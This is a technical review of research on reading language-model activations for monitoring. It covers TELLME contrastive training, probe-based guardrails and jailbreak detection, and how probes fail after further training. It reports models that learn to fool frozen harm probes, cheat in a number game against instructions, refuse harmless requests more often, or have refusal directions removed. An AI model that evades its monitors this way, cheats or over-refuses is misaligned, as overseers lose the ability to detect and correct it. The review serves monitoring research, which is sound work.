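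Steering never became effective in most of these models, although the paper's subtitle says that representations become readable before they become causal. The lag between the probe and the model's own answers did narrow, and in the 12-billion-parameter model the AUROC of those answers rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over training. The probes were nearly perfect when the answers were still close to guessing, so the probes may have relied on simple cues in the prompts.

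The steering method is another reason for caution, because a probe's weights can detect a concept well and still be a poor direction to add. Xun's results are strong evidence against steering with a probe's weights without testing them, but they don't rule out that a difference-in-means direction would have worked at the same checkpoints.

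## Does separating behaviours make a model easier to monitor from inside?

A monitor only has to read a behaviour, so it can work even if steering that behaviour would change others. A model is monitorable to the extent that a monitor can reliably detect what the model is doing from its activations or text. Chen and colleagues, who used effective rank, angles and distances to compare behaviours, argue that separating a model's behaviours makes it more monitorable. Their method, TELLME, trains the model to separate them. In their tests, this greatly improved a monitor that compares activations with class averages, but improved a linear probe much less. On Llama, a linear probe on the original model was more accurate than the class-average monitor on the trained one.

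### The argument for looking inside

The argument has four steps:

1. A model's written reasoning can misreport how it reached an answer.
2. Its activations are closer to the computation that produced the answer.
3. A monitor can read activations more reliably if each behaviour forms a tight cluster, far from the others.
4. Developers should therefore train models to form such clusters.

A model's written reasoning is the obvious thing to monitor because anyone can read it, but it can hide why the model gave its answer. For example, if a user hints at a wrong answer, the model may adopt the hint and then write a calculation that leads to it. Reading the calculation would not reveal the real reason for the answer. *SEER* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the TELLME paper, cites two studies in which models gave unfaithful explanations. This supports the claim that written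 reasoning can mislead, but not any claim about how often it does.

The experiments on TELLME don't test this step. Most of them use finished questions and answers from a dataset called BeaverTails, which a careful reader could label as harmful or harmless from the text alone. Better accuracy on these examples is therefore weak evidence that a monitor would catch something that isn't visible in the text.

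Activations are closer to the computation in that later layers compute the output from them. FAR.AI, a research organisation, argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that monitors can use activations to find knowledge that is in a model but not in its output. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), much of this research rests on a similar premise, that safety-relevant information may be easier to read from activations than to bring out in behaviour.

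The evidence from probes is mixed. In *Structured but Silent*, probes detected disguised requests more often than text classifiers did, which supports the premise. But von Klinski and colleagues found that most existing lie probes tracked whether an answer followed instructions. So a monitor that uses activations close to the computation can still track the wrong property.

Monitoring activations might also give an earlier warning than monitoring text. In their plain-language summary, Chen and colleagues say monitors can recognise risky behaviour before the model produces harmful text. However, TELLME acts on the activation at the last token of a complete question and answer, when the harmful text already exists.

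### Why tight clusters might help

Tight clusters help some monitors more than others. The simplest monitor averages the activations for each behaviour and assigns a new example to the behaviour with the most similar average. With two behaviours, this is much like scoring examples along the difference-in-means direction, so other properties such as praise can cause errors. A linear probe can adjust its weights to cancel out these properties. Training that removes unrelated variation should therefore help the monitor that uses averages most.

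An informal toy experiment distinguishes readability from compactness. Small transformers moved through a grid without seeing their absolute position, so they had to track it internally. Training some of them to predict further ahead than the next token raised a linear probe's accuracy for the exact position from about 0.71 to 0.95. A strong nonlinear probe could not recover the position from the model trained only on next-token prediction either, so the extra training had added information rather than just rearranging it.

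One training objective compressed the activations much more than the others did, but its monitors were no more efficient or robust. The experiment suggests that training can make a model easier to monitor, and that compression need not be the reason. A position in a grid is easy to monitor, though, because the model has no incentive to hide it.

### How TELLME works

TELLME starts from examples that people have sorted into classes. In the main safety test, the classes are safe answers and five kinds of risk: discrimination, unethical but non-violent behaviour, privacy violations, sexual content, and violence. Each class has about 1,600 training examples. Chen and colleagues take the last token's activation from a layer 80% of the way through the model and scale it to length 1.

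At each training step, they sample several classes and two examples from each. Let zₖ and zₖ′ be the two scaled activations from class k. The contrastive loss is

L_d = −average over k of ln [exp(zₖ·zₖ′/σ) / Σⱼ exp(zₖ·zⱼ′/σ)]

where the sum covers all the sampled classes and σ is a small constant. The loss is low when an example is much closer in angle to its own class than to any other. Suppose there are two classes, σ is 0.1, and two examples of the same class have a cosine of 0.95. If examples of different classes have a cosine of 0.87, the loss is 0.37. If that cosine falls to 0.27, the loss is only 0.001.

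Pulling activations apart could damage the model, so a second loss, the retain loss, limits the change:

L_r = average ‖h_new − h_old‖ − α · average KL(new output ‖ old output)

The first term compares activations before and after training on general-purpose examples. The second compares the model's output probabilities on the sorted examples, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. The full loss is L_d + λL_r, where α and λ set the weights.

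The minus sign in front of the KL term contradicts the text, which calls the term a penalty. Training minimises the full loss, so the formula as printed would reward the model for changing its output. The sign is probably a misprint, since it would be correct in reinforcement learning, which maximises its objective. An ablation on Llama fits this explanation, because the model kept its general abilities best when the retain loss included the KL term.

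The training adjusts only added weights, about 42 million for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and takes about eight hours on four GPUs.

Contrastive training gives the model a different incentive from training against a probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models trained against a frozen probe learned to satisfy it while still complying with harmful requests. TELLME's loss rewards a model for representing a harmful example similarly to other harmful examples, so hiding the harm would increase the loss. The loss applies only to examples people have labelled, which the model reads rather than writes.

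### The gains by monitor

Chen and colleagues tested two activation-reading monitors on three tasks. The third task was to spot answers written to exploit a reward model, for example through padding or repetition. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B before and after TELLME.

| Task | Class averages | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Five risks and safe answers | 59.2 → 73.0 | 77.8 → 78.8 |
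| Safe or harmful | 73.4 → 82.5 | 82.9 → 84.6 |
| Exploiting a reward model | 76.5 → 89.0 | 92.8 → 96.3 |

The class-average monitor gained between 9 and 14 points, and the linear probe gained between 1 and 3.5. On the task with several risks, the test set has 200 examples per class, so the probe's gain is about 12 examples out of 1,200, which sampling error alone could explain. The gain on the third task is more convincing because the probe's error rate fell by about half, from 7.2% to 3.7%.

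Changing the monitor could improve monitoring of Llama more than retraining the model. On all three tasks, the linear probe on the original model beat the class-average monitor on the trained one. Both the probe and TELLME need labelled examples.

In one example, a user asks how to find information on someone, and the assistant suggests searching online. Before training, the activation's similarity was 0.96 to the average safe answer and 0.94 to the average privacy violation, so the monitor that compares activations with class averages wrongly classified it as safe. After training, the similarities were 0.54 and 0.98, so the monitor classified it as a privacy violation. The linear probe also misclassified the example before training and classified it correctly afterwards.

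Applying TELLME at three depths at once raised the probe's accuracy on the task with several risks to 80.3%, but didn't consistently help the class-average monitor, which did slightly worse on the other two tasks than with a single layer.

The earlier version of SEER reports different results for the linear probe. With several risks, the probe's accuracy rose from 78.3% to 90.8% on Llama but fell from 93.1% to 91.9% on Qwen2.5-7B. On safe or harmful answers, its accuracy on Qwen fell from 91.2% to 82.1%. For the original Qwen with several risks, the earlier version reports a probe accuracy of 93.1%, while the later one reports 77.4%. Estimates of the probe's gain evidently depend a lot on the set-up, so I would not rely on any single figure.

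Chen and colleagues also compared TELLME with a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B. With several risks, the class-average monitor was 66.3% accurate on the original activations, 71.0% on the autoencoder's features and 80.1% after TELLME. The comparison favours TELLME because it uses the labels, while a sparse autoencoder learns features without them.

The third monitor is a text judge, a language model that reads the question and answer and writes "safe" or "unsafe", along with the kind of risk if asked. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned each model as a judge and then applied TELLME without the KL term:

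| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or harmful | 67.4 → 81.0 | 75.1 → 82.7 | 84.7 → 84.6 |
| Five risks and safe answers | 57.8 → 61.7 | 74.8 → 78.5 | 83.0 → 81.5 |

The judges based on Llama and Qwen improved, while the one based on Mistral, which had been the most accurate, got slightly worse on both tasks. In SEER, where the separation training came before the fine-tuning, accuracy on safe or harmful answers fell from 84.7% to 83.8% for Mistral and to 84.1% for Gemma. These small losses show that separating activations doesn't always help a model classify what it reads.

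### What changes in the activations

The geometric scores improved much more consistently than the monitors did. The table compares the six safety classes before and after training.

| Model | Effective rank | Coding rate | Distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 102 → 28 | 442 → 415 | 12.1 → 42.5 | 30° → 74° |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 160 → 34 | 456 → 420 | 161.3 → 278.6 | 69° → 76° |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 118 → 20 | 409 → 400 | 6.0 → 40.0 | 24° → 77° |

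These improvements are unsurprising, because the contrastive loss directly rewards small angles within a class and large angles between classes. They are good evidence that the training worked as designed, but only weak evidence that the model is easier to monitor. On Llama, the average angle between classes more than doubled, while the linear probe's score rose by one point.

In the comparison of training losses, separation, like compactness, poorly predicted probe accuracy. TELLME's loss produced an average distance of 282.5 and an angle of 76 degrees, compared with 18.7 and 22 degrees for the triplet loss. The class-average monitor was about equally accurate with both (79.1% and 78.9%), and the linear probe was slightly better with the triplet loss (80.3% against 79.3%). A third loss gave a distance of 1.5 and an angle of 6 degrees, and neither monitor exceeded 46%. Some separation may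 be necessary, but beyond a certain point, more seems to make little difference.

The geometric scores can also conflict. In SEER, Chen and colleagues separated branches of mathematics, such as algebra and number theory, in Qwen2.5-7B. The distance between classes rose from 122 to 249 and the effective rank fell from 276 to 67, and both changes suggest better separation. But the angle fell from 65 to 26 degrees, which suggests worse separation, even though the loss acts on angles.

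One possible explanation is that training also gave the activations a larger shared offset, which shrinks angles but leaves distances unchanged. A researcher would report success after measuring only the distance, but failure after measuring only the angle.

### The bound on generalisation

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why separation should help a monitor on new examples. They adapt an existing theorem about classifiers, which compares the error rate on new examples with the results on n training examples. Define a classifier's margin on an example as its score for the right class minus its highest score for any other class, so a margin of 0 or less is an error. For any chosen threshold τ above 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

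error on new examples ≤ M + average over classes of (L/τ)·V + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

M is the share of training examples whose margin is at most τ. V measures how spread out a class is. If we draw two random samples of the same size from the class and pair up their activations so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, V is the expected average distance between partners. L is the most that the margin can change per unit of distance in activation space.

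Tight clusters reduce V, and greater separation should reduce M because fewer examples lie near a boundary. The last term depends only on the amount of data and the chosen confidence level. With 9,600 examples and 95% confidence, it is about 1.2 percentage points.

Greater distances alone don't lower the bound. If we double every activation and adjust the classifier to give the same scores, V doubles and L halves, so their product stays the same. This is another reason to be cautious about the distances in the table.

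The theorem doesn't prove that TELLME lowers the bound. The argument assumes that L stays constant during training, although pulling classes apart could make the margin change more sharply between them. It also assumes that the separated activations allow a classifier with larger margins, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The higher monitoring accuracies are consistent with both assumptions but don't test them individually.

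Two further conditions limit how the bound applies to a real monitor. The theorem treats the activations as fixed, but TELLME uses labelled examples to shape them. Those examples will then be more tightly clustered and better separated than new ones, so a bound calculated from them would be too optimistic. The theorem also assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so it gives no guarantee for kinds of deception absent from the training data.

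### Effects on refusals and general ability

TELLME also changed how the models responded to requests, although it doesn't train them to refuse. For these tests, Chen and colleagues separated safe answers from harmful ones and switched off the KL term so that the output could change. SaladBench measures how often a model responds safely to harmful requests. XSTest measures how often it refuses harmless ones, such as those that only sound dangerous. General ability is an average over three benchmarks, and all scores are percentages.

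| Model | Safe responses, SaladBench | Refusals of harmless requests, XSTest | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.2 → 96.6 | 6.4 → 18.0 | 67.1 → 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6 → 98.3 | 16.0 → 23.2 | 70.6 → 71.0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 76.5 → 88.3 | 14.4 → 9.2 | 51.6 → 49.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97.6 → 98.1 | 20.4 → 14.0 | 66.8 → 66.7 |

All four models became safer by this measure, but Llama refused harmless requests almost three times as often as before, and Qwen also refused more of them. Llama's result looks like a poor trade, since its safe responses rose by only 2.4 points while its mistaken refusals rose by 11.6. Mistral improved on both measures, so extra refusals are not inevitable.

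When Chen and colleagues applied TELLME to four larger models that process both images and text (Qwen3-VL, 8 to 235 billion parameters), the change in safety scores depended on the benchmark. Scores rose by 6 to 14 points on VLSBench, which counts refusals and warnings as safe. They changed by only −1.2 to +0.8 points on MSSBench, which also includes safe requests and penalises a model for refusing them. The training evidently made these models more cautious, but there is little sign that it made them better at telling safe requests from harmful ones.

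These changes matter for monitoring because a developer who trains a model to be easier to monitor may deploy one that behaves differently. The KL term is supposed to prevent this, and general ability fell more when the researchers removed it in an ablation. The retain loss mattered less when the separated classes were safety risks than when they were branches of mathematics or fields of knowledge, where the training acts on abilities the benchmarks measure.

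TELLME also requires labelled examples of every behaviour in advance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's representations of behaviours absent from training may not change. This is a serious limitation for detecting deception, because the most concerning cases may be ones nobody has seen. Researchers could label known deceptive answers, but a model may not represent a deceptive answer it reads in the same way as its own deception.

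### Monitoring a model without changing it

Probes can also monitor a model without retraining it. According to *Speculative Probing* (2026), Kramár and colleagues have deployed such probes at production scale for Google's Gemini. This approach avoids the risk of losing ability through retraining, and the model's answers change only if the monitor intervenes.

Frozen models may already have much of the separation that such monitors need. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models abstracts from six scientific fields. In the later layers, a flat boundary could separate most pairs of fields perfectly. The usual exception was computer science and electrical engineering, which share much of their vocabulary. The researchers left out fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts, because with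 so few examples, the larger models' many dimensions could make separation trivial.

They then built a guardrail, a monitor that blocks harmful requests, for Llama 3.1 8B. It is a six-layer neural network that reads the activation of Llama's final layer just before Llama writes its first token. It classifies each prompt as benign or harmful, and as direct or adversarial, meaning phrased to get round the model's safety training. On the test set it was 94.06% accurate across the four classes, although the paper's introduction gives 96.7%. Its AUROC for harmful intent alone was 0.98.

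Saglam and colleagues compared the guardrail with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that classifies prompts from their text. The guardrail blocked more harmful prompts, even though it has 13.9 million parameters and Llama Guard has 8 billion. It cut harmful responses by more than half. Its main drawback was that it also blocked more benign prompts with adversarial phrasing.

Part of this advantage may come from the data. The guardrail's training prompts came from WildJailbreak, which also supplied most of the test prompts, whereas Llama Guard was an existing general-purpose classifier. How much the guardrail depends on separated clusters is also unclear, because a six-layer network can learn curved boundaries between classes that overlap along every individual direction. Its success is good evidence that a frozen model's activations contain useful information about harm, but not that each behaviour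 needs its own compact region.

Disentangling can also happen outside the model. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) do this to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what it would normally refuse. They distinguish a prompt's goal, such as cheating in an online exam, from its framing, such as a scene in a film script. Many jailbreaks keep a harmful goal and change only the framing.

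The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite prompts by changing either the goal or the framing and keeping the other the same. They trained a small network, ReDAct, to turn each activation of a frozen model into a goal vector and a framing vector. As in TELLME, a contrastive loss pulls related examples together, here goal vectors from prompts with the same goal and framing vectors from prompts with the same framing. Another term penalizes pairs of goal and framing vectors that point the same way, and a third requires that the original activation can be reconstructed from the pair.

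The separation was only partial, especially in the framing vectors. In Llama 3 8B, a prompt's goal accounted for 37% of the variance in the goal vectors, and its framing accounted for 18%. In the framing vectors, the framing accounted for 22% and the goal for 18%.

Farzam and colleagues don't aim for complete separation, because goal and framing depend on each other in any coherent prompt. If they were independent, any goal combined with any framing would make a coherent prompt. Forcing the vectors apart could also discard information that a detector needs.

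The alignment score is the average squared dot product of the two vectors. A score of 0 would not prove that the vectors carry different information, since orthogonal directions can hold copies of the same concept. The shares of variance are therefore better evidence of disentanglement than the alignment score.

FrameShield, a jailbreak detector, learns how framing vectors normally vary from about 1,200 benign prompts. It flags a prompt as a possible jailbreak if its framing vector is more unusual than 95% of benign ones. With a free choice of which layer to read, it was more accurate than JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads activations, on all eight models tested. The gain ranged from one percentage point on Llama 3 8B (76% against 75%) to 28 points on Qwen2.5-7B (94% against 66%). The two detectors differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of separating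 framing from goal.

A second comparison, on the jailbreaks from which the researchers built their dataset, is harder to interpret. For Llama 3 8B, FrameShield was 96% accurate and JBShield 77%, but both had an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines missed jailbreaks and false alarms into one number. If F1 has its usual definition, these figures imply that fewer than a fifth of FrameShield's test prompts were jailbreaks, compared with about two thirds or more of JBShield's, so the two accuracies are not comparable.

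Developers normally have to rebuild a monitor for a frozen model when they replace that model. Training models to a standard arrangement could avoid this, but it may not be necessary, because Bakker and Louizos (2026) found in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that independently trained models already organise information in compatible ways. They describe activations from all layers relative to a set of reference points, then apply a probe trained on one model to another without new labels. On average, the transferred probe keeps at least 85% of the AUROC above chance that a probe trained on the second model would reach. If that probe had an AUROC of 0.90, for example, keeping 85% would give the transferred probe an AUROC of 0.84.

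## How are a model's representations compared before and after training?

Developers often train an existing model further and then need to know whether its old probes and steering vectors still work. If a probe fails after training, the concept may have moved to other directions, it may no longer be linearly readable, or the model may be writing different text. Researchers tell these cases apart by recording both models' activations on the same inputs, comparing their geometry, testing the old probe and then refitting it. They also need a control model to measure what further training changes by itself.

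### Same text, same layer, same token

Researchers run the same labelled texts through the model before and after training and record activations at the same layer and token. If each version writes its own answers instead, the activations differ because the texts differ. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a model trained against harmfulness probes answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a chicken "bomb dish". A harmfulness probe should give the recipe a low score even if the model still represents harm exactly as before, so the low score is not evidence that training changed the representation.

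Fel and colleagues avoid this problem when they study cheating in a number game. They save transcripts written by the original model and run every later checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) on the same transcripts.

Differences in prompt format can also affect the comparison. Post-trained models normally receive prompts in a chat template, which adds markers around each turn of the conversation. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on identical plain prompts and treated comparisons between different formats as confounded.

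The result of a comparison can depend on which tokens are used. Laubrock asked language models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, then copied activations from one checkpoint into another. In two models with checkpoints from each stage of post-training, copying the activations of the tokens after the text carried over the change in the answers at the middle layers and later, but copying those of the text's tokens did not. A researcher who compared only the text's tokens at those layers would have missed the change.

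### Comparing directions, subspaces and whole layers

Two checkpoints of one model usually have corresponding coordinates because they developed from the same initial weights. Researchers can therefore compare directions by cosine similarity and subspaces by principal angles, just as they compare two behaviours within one model. Independently trained models lack this correspondence because, as *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) points out, the same computation can appear in rotated or reordered coordinates.

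Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layers without matching their coordinates. Let X and Y hold the two models' activations for the same inputs, with one row per input and the mean of each column subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one set of activations is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if no coordinate in one set correlates with any coordinate in the other. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses CKA alongside cosines and principal angles. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) calculates it between the pretrained model and each later checkpoint to track how far fine-tuning has moved the activations.

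Alternatively, researchers can rotate one model's activations, X, onto the other's, Y, and measure the distance that remains. They choose the rotation Q that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖. The best choice is Q = UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY, and it may include a reflection. A rotation in thousands of dimensions can fit noise, so it is safer to choose Q on one set of texts and measure the distance on another.

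*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that representations, as measured by CKA, changed most in the later layers of all four models. The result also depends on which tokens are compared. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compares copies of a model fine-tuned to translate different languages. Even at layer 36, CKA between copies was often above 0.95 for the source text but in some cases below 0.20 for the translation. Some of that drop may occur because the translations are in different languages, although the paper reports the same pattern between each copy and the base model.

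*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) combines principal angles with CKA because principal angles compare two subspaces, while CKA compares how the examples are arranged inside them. Suppose agreement and praise vary equally and independently along perpendicular directions in a plane. If training shrinks the agreement signal to a tenth of its size, the plane stays the same and both principal angles are 0, but CKA within the plane falls to 0.71. If training moves both signals unchanged into a perpendicular plane, both principal angles are 90 degrees and CKA is 1.

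Both measures can miss a change that affects a monitor. If training swaps the agreement and praise directions, the plane they span is unchanged and CKA is still 1, because the swap only reflects the activations, but the old agreement probe now detects praise.

### When a direction turns by 60 degrees

Probes show more directly what happened to one concept. Suppose the means of two equally common classes, such as honest and deceptive answers, are four standard deviations apart, with equal noise in every direction. A probe along the difference in means has an AUROC of about 0.998. Now suppose training turns that difference by an angle θ without changing its length or the noise. The separation along the frozen probe's weights shrinks from s standard deviations to s cos θ, so

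AUROC = Φ(s cos θ / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two examples, each with its own noise.

At 60 degrees, the separation is 2 and the frozen probe's AUROC falls to about 0.92. Refitting the probe to the new direction brings its AUROC back to 0.998. Small turns have little effect on the frozen probe, which still scores 0.993 at 30 degrees, but its score drops to 0.69 at 80 degrees and 0.5 at 90.

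The next table extends the example to other changes in a layer with 2,048 dimensions, assuming enough examples to ignore sampling error.

| Effect of training | Angle between old and new difference in means | CKA | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 1 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| The concept's direction turns | 60° | 0.998 | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| The whole layer rotates | 60° | 1 | 0.92 | 0.998 |
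| The distance between the classes halves | 0° | 0.997 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| The difference between the classes disappears | undefined | 0.994 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The frozen probe scores 0.92 whether the direction turns or the distance halves, and only refitting the probe distinguishes the two changes. Cosine similarity does not detect the halving because it does not depend on length. CKA barely changes even when the whole concept is lost, because the concept affects only one of 2,048 dimensions. A high CKA is therefore good evidence that most of a layer is intact, but very weak evidence that any particular behaviour is.

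AUROC also misses shifts that move all scores equally, even though they can make a fixed threshold fail. Suppose the classes are centred at −2 and 2 along the probe's weights and the monitor flags every score above 0. If training moves all activations down by 3 in this direction, the centres move to −5 and −1. The AUROC is still 0.998, but the monitor now flags only about 16% of the positive examples. Laubrock standardises each checkpoint's activations separately before transferring a probe, which removes such shifts and isolates the direction. That is sensible for studying geometry, but the result may overstate how well a deployed monitor with a fixed threshold would perform.

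### What a control model adds

Any further training changes a model's activations somewhat. To isolate the effect of a particular kind of data, researchers need to train a second copy of the original model on neutral data, using the same settings and number of steps. They can then subtract the changes that both copies share.

Laubrock used this design to study how post-training affects judgements of authorship. Laubrock fine-tuned five copies of the OLMo 2 7B base model on the same 20,000 conversations, varying only a small set of added judgements. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts improved the model's answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but reversed the ordering of its answers on chat messages. Probes on the text's tokens changed little. Together, these results are good evidence that the added judgements changed how the model used its representation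 more than the representation itself.

*Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming* shows what can go wrong without such a control. It compares three versions of a Qwen3 model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. One version learned from ordinary preferences, one from preferences for long answers and one from preferences for flattery. At layer 6, a linear probe identified which version an activation came from with 1.000 accuracy, compared with 0.659 for shuffled labels.

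However, the three versions behaved almost identically. Their average sycophancy scores were 0.408, 0.409 and 0.407, and the answers from the version trained to write at length were only about 1% longer than the ordinary version's. The paper concludes that the models had acquired hidden objectives that behavioural tests couldn't detect.

A simpler explanation is that the training failed to instil the behaviours and the probe recognised traces of three different training runs. The paper also reports that no layer's activations could linearly predict how sycophantic an answer was, which supports this explanation. Besides using different data, both gaming versions had four times the learning rate of the ordinary one, three passes through the data instead of two, and twice the adapter rank (a measure of how many independent changes to the weights training can make).

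The same problem affects the paper's comparison of directions. It computes a direction for each gaming version by subtracting the ordinary version's mean activation from the gaming version's. The two directions are 85.2 degrees apart at layer 6 and 17.1 at layer 35, which the paper interprets as separate behaviours that converge near the output. But the harsher training that both gaming versions received could also produce a shared direction. A control with the same training settings and neutral preferences would distinguish between these explanations.

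The angle at layer 6 is also doubtful. The paper gives the distances between the three mean activations there as 14.3, 21.1 and 7.25. A triangle with these sides has an angle of only about 8 degrees at the ordinary version's corner, so the distances and the angle cannot both describe the same activations.

### Truthfulness and refusal after ordinary post-training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied which directions persist when a base model is trained into an assistant. For Llama 3.1 8B, they compared the base model, a version fine-tuned only on examples, and the final Instruct model. They computed a truthfulness direction in each by taking the difference between the mean representations of true and false statements. The three directions had high cosine similarity.

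They then tested whether the base model's direction could classify statements using the Instruct model's activations. Each row of the table shows the percentage accuracy on one dataset, with the direction computed from the other five.

| Statements about | Base direction in the base model | Instruct direction in Instruct | Base direction in Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
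| Spanish words | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The base direction did better than the Instruct model's own direction on three datasets and was never more than 2.3 points worse. It also steered the Instruct model about as well. Du and colleagues measured how far adding or subtracting a direction moved the model between "TRUE" and "FALSE", as a share of the largest possible change. The share was 0.66 to 0.90 with the base direction and 0.62 to 0.88 with the model's own. Results for Mistral 7B were similar on both tests. This is strong evidence that ordinary post-training largely preserves the truthfulness direction, at least for short, unambiguous statements.

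The refusal direction transferred much less well. Du and colleagues computed it as the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests, then removed it to suppress refusals or added it to cause them. The table shows the percentage of requests that the final, post-trained models refused.

| Model | Direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
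| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 98 | 0 |
| | Its own | 1 | 100 |
| | Fine-tuned version's | 36 | 98 |
| | Base model's | 95 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 98 | 2 |
| | Its own | 0 | 75 |
| | Base model's | 87 | 9 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | None | 85 | 3 |
| | Its own | 4 | 68 |
| | Base model's | 13 | 27 |

In Llama and Gemma, the base direction had little effect in either test. Du and colleagues say that transfer failed in Qwen too, but removing the base direction there cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, almost as much as removing Qwen's own direction did. Transfer also partly worked in the fine-tuned version of Llama, where adding the base direction led the model to refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing it left refusals of harmful requests at 99%.

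For Llama, the low cosine similarity between the base and post-trained refusal directions is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the most effective token for each model separately. They took the base direction from the fourth-last token of the prompt and the Instruct direction from the last. They also used different prompt templates for the two models. For Gemma, they took both directions from layer 23 and the last token, so the poor transfer is stronger evidence, though the templates still differed.

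The base direction may also represent something other than refusal. The Llama base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so the difference between harmful and harmless requests may mostly reflect harmfulness, which Zhao and colleagues found to be separate from refusal. The direction still has some connection to refusal, because adding it raised the base model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 1% to 59%. A safer conclusion is that post-training greatly strengthens refusal and changes which direction controls it most effectively.

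Transfer can also work in only one direction. Du and colleagues copied activations for true statements into runs on false ones to see whether this would change the answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Copying from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but copying the other way often failed. The post-trained model could evidently still use the base model's representations of facts, but it also had new ones that the base model could not use.

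Laubrock's results fit the view that post-training often leaves a concept readable by probes while changing how the model uses it. In every model, probes classified negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" as true or false almost perfectly. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training corrected their answers. For authorship, post-training made the answers worse, lowering their separation by an average of 0.34 standard deviations, which would reduce an AUROC of 0.50 to about 0.41. A change in a model's answers is therefore weak evidence that its encoding of the concept has changed.

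### Five levels of monitoring

Developers can also use a probe's readings to guide training, for example by penalising a model when the probe detects cheating. The training then acts on the same signal that the monitor reads. Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguish five levels of monitoring to describe what remains readable afterwards:

1. The original linear probe, unchanged.
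2. A refitted linear probe at the same layer.
3. A nonlinear probe at the same layer.
4. A probe at another layer of the same model.
5. A separate model that evaluates the input or output.

Success at the fifth level doesn't show that the trained model's own activations still reveal the concept.

The researchers tested three concepts: sycophancy, cheating and harmfulness. They studied sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B, which they trained on preferences while penalising its reliance on a sycophancy direction. They studied cheating in Qwen3.5-9B, using a number game in which the model could open a file containing the answer but had been told not to. They studied harmfulness in Mistral 7B and in a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. The table gives AUROC for sycophancy and harmfulness, and balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the two classes) for cheating. The cheating and harmfulness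 results come from runs in which training could change the activations directly through the probe's score.

| Concept | Original probe before | Original probe after | Refitted linear probe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.981 | 0.931 | 1.00 |
| Cheating | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmfulness | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

In all three cases, a refitted linear probe recovered most or all of the original performance, so the concept had moved but remained linearly readable. The original probe kept more of its performance when its score served only as a reward for what the model wrote, scoring 0.87 to 0.90 for cheating and 0.84 to 0.86 for harmfulness. In the harmfulness control, the original probe still scored 0.87 after training without a harm penalty, so further training alone doesn't explain the large drop in the table.

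A longer run on Mistral gave a more extreme result. After 400 updates, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Refitted linear probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.87 across the layers. Nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher, about the same gain as in the control, so there is little sign that the harmfulness information had become nonlinear. The exact figures are uncertain because the harmfulness experiments used one random seed per setting.

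The harmfulness results also show that the angle between directions poorly predicts whether a probe still works. With one of the rewards, Mistral's difference-in-means direction turned by about 50 degrees, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. The equal-noise formula predicts a fall from 0.87 to about 0.77. When training acted directly through the probe, the direction turned by up to 62 degrees and the AUROC fell below the 0.70 that the formula predicts for that angle.

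A probe can still work after such a turn. For example, if the difference in means changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1.2), it turns by 50 degrees. A probe that uses only the first coordinate still measures the same separation, because the change is entirely in a second property that the probe ignores.

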